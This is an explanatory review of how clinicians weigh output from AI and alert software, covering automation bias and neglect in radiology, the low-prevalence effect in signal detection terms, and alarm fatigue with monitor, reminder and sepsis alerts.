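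It is unclear whether people defer to software more than to each other. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first opinion when it came from an AI than when it came from a colleague. They also dismissed a few of the AI's correct detections.

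### Evidence that radiologists give AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) reached an apparently opposite conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding, sometimes with the patient's clinical history and sometimes with probabilities from an AI model given only the image. The main analysis covered two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. The average judgement of five chest specialists served as the correct answer.

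The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average. Their accuracy improved when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI was uncertain.

To explain this, the researchers fitted a model of how a radiologist combines the AI's output with her own reading:

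log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's output) + d × log(odds from her own reading)

In this model, an ideal reasoner has a weight of 1 on both the AI (b) and her own reading (d), and uses a likelihood ratio that counts only what the AI adds to that reading. Automation bias means that b is larger than d, so she gives the AI too much weight relative to her own reading. The researchers call the opposite case, where b is smaller than d, automation neglect. This is what they found, with estimates of 0.26 for b and 0.88 for d.

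Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of a finding, and the AI supplies independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. She should raise her estimate to 71%. With the estimated weights, she raises it only to about 35%.

Underweighting alone cannot explain why AI sometimes made the radiologists perform worse. A radiologist who gives her own reading its full weight and the AI too little adjusts her assessment in the right direction but not far enough, so in the model any resulting change to her decision is an improvement. The harm comes from another mistake, called signal dependence neglect, in which she treats the AI's conclusion as independent of her own even though both are based on the same X-ray.

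Suppose that 10% of patients have the finding, and that a faint shadow leads the radiologist to estimate a 20% chance. The AI reports 30% based on the same shadow. Compared with the 10% base rate, 30% looks like new evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. If the AI's estimate reflects only what she has already considered, she should stay at 20%. The model predicts that she will move to about 30%, because she counts the shadow twice but gives the AI less than full weight. With full weight she would move to 49%, so underweighting the AI limits the error from double counting.

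This mistake can even push a radiologist's judgement in the wrong direction. That happens when the AI's output looks like evidence for a finding but, given what she already knows, is evidence against it. The researchers classified 22.5% of the readings this way, and AI assistance made those readings less accurate. It improved accuracy in another 25.1%, which helps explain why average accuracy hardly changed.

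### Reconciling the two results

Incentives probably do not explain the difference. Agarwal and colleagues offered some radiologists the chance of a $120 bonus for accuracy, which did not significantly change the results. But this is a weak test of incentives in a hospital, where a missed cancer can lead to a lawsuit.

The format of the output may matter more. The radiologists in Dratsch's study saw a finished answer they could accept, while those in Agarwal's saw a probability they had to combine with their own estimate. A triage flag is closer to a finished answer. But none of these experiments showed the same readers the same output in both formats, so the effect of format alone is unknown.

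The tasks differed as well. Finding a small cancer or aneurysm requires a search, and software can change where readers look before they have formed an opinion. Agarwal's model describes how readers combine their own opinion with the software's, and takes their own largely as given. Radiologists in Agarwal's experiment took about 4% longer with AI, so their effort did not seem to fall, whereas Kim's readers were 24% faster.

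The most important difference is that Taib and colleagues measured the harm only in cases where the software was wrong, while Agarwal and colleagues averaged over all of its output. Even a perfect reasoner would do worse with the software's help on cases selected for its errors. If she thought a scan had a 40% chance of showing a dissection, an all-clear from the detector in the earlier example should lower her estimate to about 9%, assuming its errors are independent of hers. Her reasoning would be correct, but whenever the detector had missed a dissection, it would move her estimate further from the truth.

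The two sets of results are therefore compatible, since radiologists can give software too little weight on average and still miss cancers because of it. The experiments with wrong output support the claim that software changes clinicians' judgements, but they do not establish that clinicians give it more weight than its accuracy warrants. The radiologists in Agarwal's study benefited from confident all-clears because most were right, but the same willingness to accept an all-clear endangers patients whose disease the software missed, whether or not its accuracy warrants that trust.

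### Does experience protect?

Experienced readers generally resisted wrong suggestions better than inexperienced ones.

| Experiment | Measure | Least experienced | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong | 19.8% | 45.5% |
| Kim and colleagues | Falsely marked spots rated certainly normal, without and with AI | 63.3% and 23.3% | 63.3% and 63.3% |
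| AuntMinnieEurope on the Milan experiment | Wrong ratings followed when shown first | 41.7% | 30.0% |

The groups in the last two experiments were tiny, with three readers each in Kim's study and two each in Milan. But the results went in the same direction in all three experiments, and Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI.

Experience seems to protect clinicians less against a wrong all-clear than against a wrong alert. Taib's readers had a median of 14 years' experience and still missed nearly half of the cancers they had found without the software. An expert can recognise a falsely marked vessel loop as harmless, but she gets no prompt to use her knowledge when the software marks nothing.

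Years of practice are also a crude measure of skill. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports a prospective study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection rate to a level similar to that of breast specialists. The generalists had more experience, with a median of 19 years compared with 11 for the specialists. Agarwal and colleagues cite a reanalysis of their data in which neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from AI, but radiologists who judged their own accuracy well gained more.

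In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane compares that prospective study with Taib's and attributes their opposing results to the human reader. The choice of cases is a simpler explanation. Taib's main result covers only cancers that the software missed, while the prospective study counted all the cancers that radiologists found with the software's help.

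### What planted errors can show

Most of these experiments used far more errors than a hospital would see, because a random sample would contain too few to study. Researchers enrich test sets for the same reason. The suggestions in Dratsch's experiment were wrong in 30% of the test cases, as were the ratings in the Milan experiment, and the software in Taib's missed 14 of 40 cancers. The experiments can show that wrong output changes judgement, and in which direction, but not how often this happens in practice.

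The harm looks rare when researchers do not plant errors in the software's output. In the lung pathology trial, accuracy got worse with AI in 0.6% of observations, and pathologists gave up a correct diagnosis for the software's wrong one in only 0.2%. Both percentages are shares of all observations, most of which involved no software error, so they do not measure how likely a pathologist was to follow an error when one occurred.

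In RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the researcher Jessie Gommers suggests that the risk from wrong output is relatively low because AI can perform as well as radiologists. Greater accuracy makes errors less common, but it may also make each one harder to catch. A radiologist who has worked for a year with software that is almost always right has less reason to be suspicious than one in an experiment where nearly a third of the suggestions are wrong. Such experiments could therefore overstate how often automation bias causes harm and understate how strongly each error sways a clinician.

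In the screening data, radiologists had caught 141 cancers among the 85,220 mammograms that the AI ruled out. If an all-clear from the AI reduced their success by the same proportion as in Taib's experiment, they would miss about 64 of these. The mammograms that the AI did not rule out included 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. Even if radiologists accepted the AI's assessment of all 66, the loss would cancel out almost all of the gain from finding them. If the effect in practice were a tenth as large, the loss would be about six cancers and the AI would be clearly worthwhile.

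The best evidence from practice suggests a net gain from AI support. Sánchez summarises MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and cancers found between screening rounds were no more common with AI. These figures include any harm from automation bias, but they can't be used to work out how many women had a cancer that a radiologist missed because the software did not flag it.

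## How rarity changes what a reader detects

Radiologists are more likely to miss a finding when it is rare, even when they read without software and pay full attention. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. It matters for triage because the finding is much more common among the scans that software flags and even rarer among the rest.

### Missing more without losing skill

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two things apart from how readily she says yes. Suppose every scan gives a radiologist some strength of evidence for an aortic dissection. Scans with a dissection give stronger evidence on average, but the two groups overlap because some healthy aortas look torn. Discriminability, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The decision criterion, c, is the strength of evidence above which she reports a dissection, measured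 from the midpoint between the averages, so a higher c is stricter.

Researchers calculate both from the hit rate (the share of dissections she reports) and the false-alarm rate (the share of healthy scans in which she reports one):

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 90% becomes 1.28.

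A radiologist who reports 90% of dissections and raises false alarms on 10% of scans without one has a sensitivity (d′) of 2.56 and a criterion (c) of 0. If she raises her criterion by half a standard deviation, she misses 22% of dissections instead of 10%, and her false alarm rate falls to 4%. Her d′ is still 2.56 because she can tell the scans apart as well as before, but she requires more evidence before reporting a dissection. That is sensible for a rare finding, because the threshold rule for detectors, which requires stronger evidence at lower prevalence, also applies to readers.

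She can also miss more tears by ending her search early. Suppose she stops before looking at the torn part of the aorta in 15% of the scans that have one, and still recognises 90% of the tears she does look at. Her hit rate drops to 76.5%. If her false alarms fall by the same proportion, to 8.5%, the formula gives a d′ of about 2.1. So d′ can fall because she searches less, even when her ability to recognise a tear hasn't changed.

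### Searching for rare targets

A non-medical experiment made the effect widely known. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, asked people to look for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent objects. Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) report in *Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms* that participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and up to 30% when only 1% did.

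Some of these misses are slips of the finger, because people who have pressed "absent" hundreds of times sometimes press it again by mistake. Kunar and colleagues tested this by letting 24 volunteers correct their last answer while they searched mammograms for a cancer that the researchers had pasted in. At 2% prevalence, corrections reduced the misses from 18.5% to 10.2%, so slips explained nearly half of them. Volunteers still missed more cancers when cancers were rare, since the corrected figure at 50% prevalence was only 0.7%. They also gave up on cancer-free images faster at low prevalence, after an average of 0.93 seconds rather than 1.04.

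The usual explanation is that when targets are rare, people need more evidence before reporting one and stop searching sooner (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*). In earlier experiments that Kunar and colleagues review, rarity changed the response criterion (c) but not sensitivity (d′), and eye tracking showed that in most misses the person had not looked at the target. However, early stopping may not explain misses in every kind of search, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects it for dynamic displays.

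The prevalence effect is hard to reduce. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts by Wolfe's group, including pairing two searchers and forcing people to respond more slowly. Only brief periods of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

### The test in a breast screening clinic

Volunteers looking for pasted-in cancers might behave differently from radiologists responsible for patients. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) therefore added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of an urban hospital's screening service over nine months (*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*). This raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and none of the 14 radiologists reported noticing a case that was out of place. Six of them later read all 100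 mammograms in a single session of about three hours.

The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session where half of the mammograms contained a cancer. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six readers, and each of the other eight was found by at least one. The false alarm rate was lower in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), but the difference was not statistically significant.

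Putting the published rates into the formulas gives a c of −0.28 in the laboratory and 0.16 in the clinic, so the radiologists became stricter in the clinic. But d′ also fell, from 1.79 to 1.37. If only the criterion had changed, false alarms in the clinic should have dropped to about 10%, but the rate was 20%. The radiologists might have searched less thoroughly in the clinic, although with only 50 healthy cases the difference is five mammograms.

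The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the extra misses in the clinic, because it should have been higher there, where the patients seemed real. The consequences of a false alarm also differed, which is a harder problem for their interpretation. Recalling a healthy woman causes her worry and further tests, but a recall in an experiment affects no patient, so radiologists might have been readier to call a mammogram suspicious in the laboratory even at the same prevalence. The researchers acknowledge that the ideal comparison is impossible, since clinicians would notice at once if half of their screening patients had cancer.

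### Why a laboratory study found no effect

Gur and colleagues (2003) varied the prevalence of several chest abnormalities, including lung nodules and rib fractures, and found almost no change in radiologists' performance. Their measure was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. This is the probability that a reader finds a randomly chosen abnormal image more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one. Under the bell-curve assumptions above,

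AUC = Φ(d′ ÷ √2)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the curve back into a proportion. The criterion does not appear in the formula. The radiologist whose misses rose from 10% to 22% has an AUC of about 0.965 before and after, so a study that measured only her AUC would report no prevalence effect.

The two studies are therefore more compatible than they look. Evans and colleagues point out that Gur's group reanalysed its data in 2008 and found that readers' confidence ratings had shifted with prevalence in a way that fits a change of criterion. The null result still suggests that rarity does not make radiologists worse at ranking images by suspicion when they rate every image in an experiment. It does not show whether they search less carefully in a busy clinic, where they are not asked to rate images.

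Feedback may also matter. In a large online experiment with pictures of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* found that rarity made people less willing to call a lesion suspicious, but only if they learned after each answer whether they had been right. Without feedback, they became, if anything, slightly more willing. Radiologists get little feedback about what they miss, but rarity may still affect them. Kunar's volunteers got no feedback either, only a statement of the prevalence before they began, and they still missed more at low prevalence. Radiologists likewise know that dissections are rare without having to learn it from their own errors.

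### One queue becomes two

Prioritisation software divides a queue into flagged and unflagged scans. In the dissection example, about one in 333 scans contains a dissection before sorting. After sorting, about one in five flagged scans contains one, compared with about one in 2,250 unflagged scans.

Signal detection theory predicts how an ideal reader would use that information. Suppose that missing a dissection is 100 times as bad as wrongly reporting one, that the reader's d′ is 3.3, and that her errors are independent of the software's. The d′ is chosen so that she misses about one dissection in ten when the queue is unsorted.

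| Stream | Scans with a dissection | Likelihood ratio needed to report one | Dissections missed | Healthy scans wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1 in 5 | 0.04 | 0.5% | 24% |
| Unsorted queue | 1 in 333 | 3.3 | 10% | 2.2% |
| Unflagged | 1 in 2,250 | 23 | 24% | 0.5% |

The reader becomes much more willing to report a dissection in a flagged scan and less willing in an unflagged one. Overall, this helps patients. Out of 10,000 scans, she misses 1.2 dissections on average instead of three, and wrongly reports about 73 instead of 219. But if the software fails to flag a patient's dissection, the chance that she also misses it rises from 10% to 24%.

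This complicates the claim that human review makes the software's errors harmless. That claim depends on readers staying attentive, but the reader in this model searches every scan as carefully as before and still misses more of the unflagged dissections, because she requires stronger evidence before reporting one. Her stricter standard is reasonable, since she knows dissections are rare among unflagged scans.

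Real readers probably change their criterion less than this. In Evans's study, the odds of cancer were about 99 times lower in the clinic than in the laboratory. An ideal reader with a d′ of 1.79 would have raised her criterion by about 2.6 standard deviations in the clinic, if the relative harm of misses and false alarms stayed the same. The radiologists raised theirs by 0.44, about a sixth as much. If the dissection reader also made only a sixth of the ideal change, she would miss about 12% of unflagged dissections, hardly more than in the unsorted queue.

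A study of extremely rare targets suggests a larger loss. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) reports a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, so detection fell by roughly the same number of percentage points each time frequency halved. Dissections make up 0.3% of the unsorted queue and 0.04% of unflagged scans, so sorting puts the dissections it fails to flag in the range where the players did worst. However, players who have to remember 78 targets may forget the rare ones, whereas a radiologist is unlikely to forget that dissections exist.

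The table also assumes that a reader can switch between two standards, one for flagged scans and one for unflagged scans. In the skin-lesion experiment, people who had just finished a block in which targets were rare, with feedback, stayed strict in the next block. If radiologists do the same, a long run of unflagged scans could make them too sceptical of the next flag.

### Tests with computer aids

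*The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) came closest to testing the two-stream prediction. Its 152 participants, recruited through a university panel, each judged 300 mammograms, 30 of which contained a cancer. A simulated aid flagged 110 mammograms, including 20 of those with cancer. Cancer was therefore present in 18% of flagged mammograms and 5% of unflagged ones. The 18% is close to the figure for flagged dissections.

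The participants used a much stricter criterion on unflagged images, as the theory predicts, while d′ did not differ significantly overall. They missed more unflagged cancers and raised more false alarms on flagged images. The gap in misses was wider when the aid labelled every image, for example with "Cancer Absent" on the unflagged ones, than when it left those images unlabelled. It was also wider when the message was "Cancer Present" rather than "Cancer Likely". Contrary to the prediction, participants missed more of the flagged cancers in one of the four versions, which showed either "Cancer Likely" or no message, and the researchers could not explain why.

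This experiment confirms the direction of the shift but gives little indication of its size in a hospital. Cancer was only about three and a half times as common in flagged images as in unflagged ones, whereas a dissection is more than 400 times as common. The participants were also not radiologists. The label "Cancer Present" might sway people whatever the prevalence, so the experiment cannot separate the label's effect from that of the higher prevalence among flagged images.

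The earlier experiments by Kunar and colleagues allow a comparison between aided and unaided searching. In one, 24 people used a red box as an aid while searching 5,000 mammograms, 2% of which contained a cancer. The box surrounded 60 of the 100 cancers, appeared in the wrong place on 20 more images with cancer, and was absent from the remaining 20. Another 24 people had searched at the same prevalence without an aid.

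| Aid, at 2% prevalence | Cancers missed |
|---|---|
| No aid in use | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 14.8% |
| No box on the image | 25.8% |

People with the aid missed an average of about 11.5% of the 100 cancers, so it did not help them overall. Only about one in 190 images without a box contained a cancer, and people with the aid missed those cancers two and a half times as often as people without it.

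False alarms on unmarked images were 2.0% in the group with the aid and 0.2% in the group without one. A stricter criterion would have reduced false alarms, so it cannot be the main reason. The group with the aid seems to have searched for less time, spending 0.67 seconds on unmarked images without a cancer, while the unaided group spent 0.93. Practice could explain part of that difference, since the group with the aid saw five times as many images and the cancer-free ones repeated across sessions.

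The result did not hold when the same laboratory asked people to look for eight different masses, four of them cancerous. At low prevalence, a third group working without an aid missed 20.0% of the cancers, and a fourth group working with one missed 16.3% of the cancers it left unmarked. The aid seems to have made the fourth group more inclined to see masses everywhere, because they raised false alarms on 32% of the unmarked images, compared with 13% in the group without it. Prevalence had no significant effect on their misses, apparently because they already missed many cancers when masses were common.

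Drew, Guthrie and Reback (2020), in *Worse in real life*, varied prevalence in an artificial task modelled on breast screening. Marks placed on likely locations made people miss more of the unmarked targets, and this effect was greater when targets were rare. An interactive aid did not have this effect. Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found that people missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched before seeing the marks. This benefit fits better with the idea that marks cut the first search short. If people missed unmarked cancers only because they knew such cancers were rare, the order should have made little difference.

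The researchers in all these experiments simulated the aid and chose where it would fail. Taib's eye-tracking study used commercial AI and experienced readers, but two-thirds of its mammograms contained a cancer. The harm it found from wrong all-clears therefore does not depend on cancers being rare, and it is unknown how much rarity would add to that harm.

Sweden's MASAI trial has already used two streams. Conti, Capetti and colleagues (2026), in *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, explain that the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 9 or lower, two read those scored 10, and all first viewed the images without the software's marks. In an early analysis, 244 cancers were detected with AI and 203 with standard reading. These totals cannot show whether readers applied a stricter standard to the low-scoring mammograms.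 If they did, any cancers lost that way were fewer than those gained elsewhere. The trial also changed the number of readers along with the prevalence.

### Rare findings and rare failures

Software can miss a large share of the cases of a rare finding and still produce few misses overall. The dissection detector misses nearly 15% of dissections, but that amounts to only about four misses in every 10,000 scans. A detector that missed just 1.5% of cases of a condition ten times as common would also miss four or five cases in 10,000 scans, so a radiologist would encounter its misses about as rarely.

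She would see about six correct flags for every dissection the first detector missed, and about 66 for every one the second missed. The second detector would give her more reason to trust it, so complacency should be stronger. It would also give her far more practice at recognising the disease, so the prevalence effect should be weaker.

Kunar's red-box experiment changed the rarity of cancer and the rarity of the aid's failures together. In each condition, 20 cancers had no box, but they were spread over 200 images at 50% prevalence and 5,000 at 2% prevalence. Readers missed 1.7% of these cancers at the higher prevalence and 25.8% at the lower. Both kinds of rarity may have contributed to the increase, and separating their effects would require an experiment that varied one while holding the other constant.

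Research on vigilance, in which people watch a display for occasional signals, gives some reason to think that rare failures are harder to notice. Evans and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed more signals when they appeared infrequently, and a radiologist checking software that is nearly always right is also looking for something infrequent. The comparison is loose because, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, the signals in vigilance experiments are brief, whereas a scan stays on the screen until the reader moves on. The radiologist therefore has time to find what the software missed, but nothing indicates which scans need that time.

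Patterson and Kunar cite an earlier experiment in which participants relied less on an aid when the researchers described it as more fallible. A hospital could truthfully tell its radiologists that the dissection detector misses one dissection in seven, or that 99.96% of its all-clears are correct. If the same effect holds for radiologists, those who heard the first description would search unflagged scans more carefully than those who heard the second.

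## Alarm fatigue: why clinicians stop responding to alerts

Alarm fatigue is a decline in clinicians' response to alerts after they have received many, most of them false or unhelpful. It leads clinicians to ignore correct alerts, so it differs from automation bias, in which they follow a wrong output. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a death that the press reported in 2010. A hospital monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal officials concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

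Most of the research comes from wards and clinics, where an ignored alert can do more damage than in radiology. A radiologist who ignores a flag still reads the scan when its turn comes, but if everyone ignores an alert about a deteriorating patient on a ward, the patient has to wait until someone notices the deterioration for another reason.

### Three explanations for a falling response

Desensitisation results from repetition. A nurse who has heard the same alarm hundreds of times stops noticing it, even if it is usually accurate.

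Overload comes from the total amount of work, including the alerts. An overloaded nurse would respond if she had the time and attention, but other tasks take up both.

Rational discounting means giving an alert little weight because experience has shown that it is usually wrong. "Fatigue" is a poor name for this, because even a well-rested nurse with nothing else to do might discount such an alert. A clinician interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said that staff did not rely on the record system's ineffective alerts, "so there's no fatigue involved there".

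The three explanations predict different results if a hospital changes its alerts. It could suppress half of them at random, which would leave the PPV unchanged, or it could keep the same number of alerts but double the PPV.

| Cause of the low response | Half the alerts, same PPV | Same number of alerts, twice the PPV |
|---|---|---|
| Desensitisation | Response rises, probably slowly | Little change |
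| Overload | Response rises at once, most of all on busy shifts | Little change |
| Rational discounting | No change | Response rises |

Overload and discounting are hard to separate in practice. A busy nurse has to leave other work undone to check an alert, so she has more reason to skip it than an idle nurse does. Halving the number of alerts would therefore make each remaining one slightly more worth checking, even for a perfectly rational nurse.

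*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* notes that researchers have not agreed on how to measure alarm fatigue and lack evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms. Some studies count a response when staff acknowledge an alert, others when staff enter a judgement on it, and others only when staff accept its advice. A doctor who reads an alert carefully and rejects it has responded by the first two measures but not by the third.

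### Alarms at the bedside

Drew and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco during March 2013. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most only displayed a message, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 audible alarms per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

Four nurse scientists then compared 12,671 alarms for six types of abnormal heart rhythm with the recorded waveforms, and judged 88.8% of them false. These made up about 3% of audible alarms, so the figure does not apply to monitor alarms in general. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can be fatal, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

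The hospital's own settings caused some of the noise. The manufacturer's default alert for atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heart rhythm, was a silent message on the monitor, but the hospital had changed it to a beep. Some patients have atrial fibrillation continuously, and for them the beep gave nurses no new information. The researchers recommended an alarm only when atrial fibrillation starts or stops.

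Alarm counts cannot show how nurses respond to alarms or whether exposure to them causes fatigue. A small German survey, *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, gives some reason to doubt that it does. Among the 70 nurses surveyed, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more alarm fatigue than those who worked fewer. But a survey of that size could easily miss a moderate difference, and the most fatigued nurses may have cut their hours.

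### Ignoring an alarm that is usually false

Suppose a nurse ignores a monitor alarm that is false 95% of the time. That rate is realistic because *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems* cites research in which 86% to 99.5% of monitor alarms were false.

The threshold rule for flagging a scan also applies to checking an alarm. If an alarm has a 5% chance of being true, the nurse should check it if a miss would be more than 19 times as bad as a wasted check. A miss is obviously that bad when the alarm signals that the heart has stopped, but probably not when it signals a few extra heartbeats.

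Checking alarms takes substantial time away from caring for the patients the alarms are supposed to protect. At the rate in San Francisco, a nurse with two patients would hear about 16 alarms an hour. If each took a minute to check, she would spend a quarter of her shift on them. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses* puts the actual share of an intensive care nurse's time at 35%.

A true alarm may also need no action. If only 7% of the true alarms needed treatment, as with ventricular tachycardia in San Francisco, about one alarm in 286 would require treatment. Checking every alarm would be justified only if a miss were at least about 285 times as bad as a wasted check.

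A nurse can check the waveform before deciding whether to walk to the bed. This takes seconds and often reveals a loose electrode or a patient brushing his teeth. Because the check is so quick, ignoring an alarm for a potentially fatal event is hard to defend, even if 95% of such alarms are false. Ignoring an alarm for a minor problem is easier to defend, but the hospital should then ask why that alarm needs to sound.

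An alert with a low PPV can still be useful if the outcome is bad enough and clinicians can prevent it. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* describes a randomised trial of software that warned doctors about patients with high-risk heart tracings. Of these patients, 2.4% died of cardiac causes when doctors received no alert, compared with 0.2% when they did. Nearly 98% would therefore have avoided a cardiac death without an alert, but there was still about one fewer cardiac death for every 45 high-risk patients whose doctors were alerted. The estimate is imprecise, as the 95% confidence interval for the relative reduction in risk is 44% to 99%.

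People do not necessarily apply the threshold rule. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) write in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* that the "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms reduce the response to later ones, is well established in other fields. They suggest it may reflect probability matching, in which people respond to about the same share of alarms as they expect to be true.

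Probability matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they prove true, gives worse results than rational discounting, though the two look similar. If 5% of alarms are true and a nurse who cannot tell which responds to 5% of them, she will reach only 5% of the true ones. She should respond to every alarm if a miss is more than 19 times as bad as a wasted check, and to none if it is less than that. Responding to only some makes sense if she has other information about which are likely to be true.

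### Reminders in the patient record

Ancker and colleagues tested whether overload or desensitisation better explains why clinicians stop responding to alerts. They analysed 1,266,325 reminders and 326,203 drug-safety alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The reminders recommended care such as vaccines or diabetes tests, and the typical clinician accepted 19.4% of them. Clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the drug alerts, and the typical clinician accepted none.

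A clinician's acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder she received per visit, and 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year. Clinicians who saw more patients or had more visits in a year did not accept fewer reminders. However, patient and visit totals partly reflect how many hours a clinician worked at the clinics, and are a poor measure of how rushed each visit was.

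The researchers interpret these results as support for overload, but a simpler explanation could account for most of the 30% drop. Clinicians may have had time to act on only a certain number of reminders in each visit. The typical clinician received 3.2 reminders per visit and accepted about 0.6 of them. If she had received 4.2 and still accepted 0.6, her acceptance rate would have been 24% lower, which is within the study's margin of error. If time was the limit, removing a reminder would raise the acceptance rate without leading to more vaccines or tests.

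The effect of repeats could be rational, because a clinician who has already decided that a reminder does not apply to a patient has good reason to dismiss it again. Clinicians overrode 87.9% of repeats for the same patient when they had overridden the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it.

The study found little sign of desensitisation. Of six new reminders that the researchers followed over time, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a decline, and patients who came late in the season had probably had the vaccine elsewhere. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% in 36 weeks.

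In the same clinics, nurse practitioners accepted a larger share of drug alerts than physicians did (0.9% versus 0.2%), even after the researchers adjusted for how complex the patients were. One possible reason is that nurse practitioners have less training in pharmacology and so learn more from the alerts.

### Sepsis alerts

Sepsis is hard to detect with alerts because its early signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, are common in hospital patients. Epic Systems, which makes patient-record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

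Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. It would have raised an alert in 6,971 stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Clinicians would have had to evaluate about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. *Errors in Table 2 and Results* (2021) corrected this number from the 15 first reported.

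Even a correct alert is of little use if the doctor already suspects sepsis. In Michigan, the model identified only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, so about one alert in 38 might have sped up treatment. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* argues that the model had learned to detect clinicians' suspicions rather than the disease, because it performed much worse on data from before they suspected sepsis.

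The same commentary reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged 13% of the model's alerts in 2023. Probability matching would predict a rate close to the PPV, which was 12% in Michigan, but the two figures come from different years and the match may be a coincidence. Rational discounting is still a plausible explanation. The emergency physician Karin Molander told Scientific American that doctors were turning off alerts from programs with many false alarms "without even acknowledging it".

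Clinicians responded much more often to another program, Johns Hopkins researchers' Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which asks the clinician to enter whether she thinks the patient has sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports 31,591 alerts among 469,419 patient encounters at five hospitals. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually, and confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated. According to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*, the researchers put the usual response to such systems at 6–45% of alerts.

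Accuracy alone cannot explain the difference in response rates. By the researchers' retrospective criteria, 8,033 of the patients flagged by TREWS had sepsis, a PPV of about 25%. That is roughly twice the Epic model's PPV in Michigan, but the response rate was nearly seven times the 13% reported for Epic. Part of the gap arises because the response rates counted different actions, acknowledging a pop-up in one case and entering an evaluation in the other. TREWS also flagged only 7% of encounters, compared with 18% of stays in Michigan, and its developers designed it with nurses and doctors from the start.

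In the TREWS data, clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly if there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours, which fits overload as a cause of alarm fatigue. Clinicians who had recently used the tool were 22% more likely to evaluate an alert promptly, the opposite of what we would expect from desensitisation, but they may have used it because they already liked it.

Although the evaluation rate was high, clinicians did not always agree with the alerts. They confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients who had sepsis by the researchers' criteria. They were more likely to dismiss such an alert if the patient lacked typical symptoms, or if it came in the evening or at night. Doctors most need the prompt for patients without typical symptoms, although some dismissals may have been right at the time.

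Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested this version on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. With thresholds set at each site to detect 60% of sepsis cases, its PPV ranged from 13% to 26%, compared with 7% to 14% for the first version.

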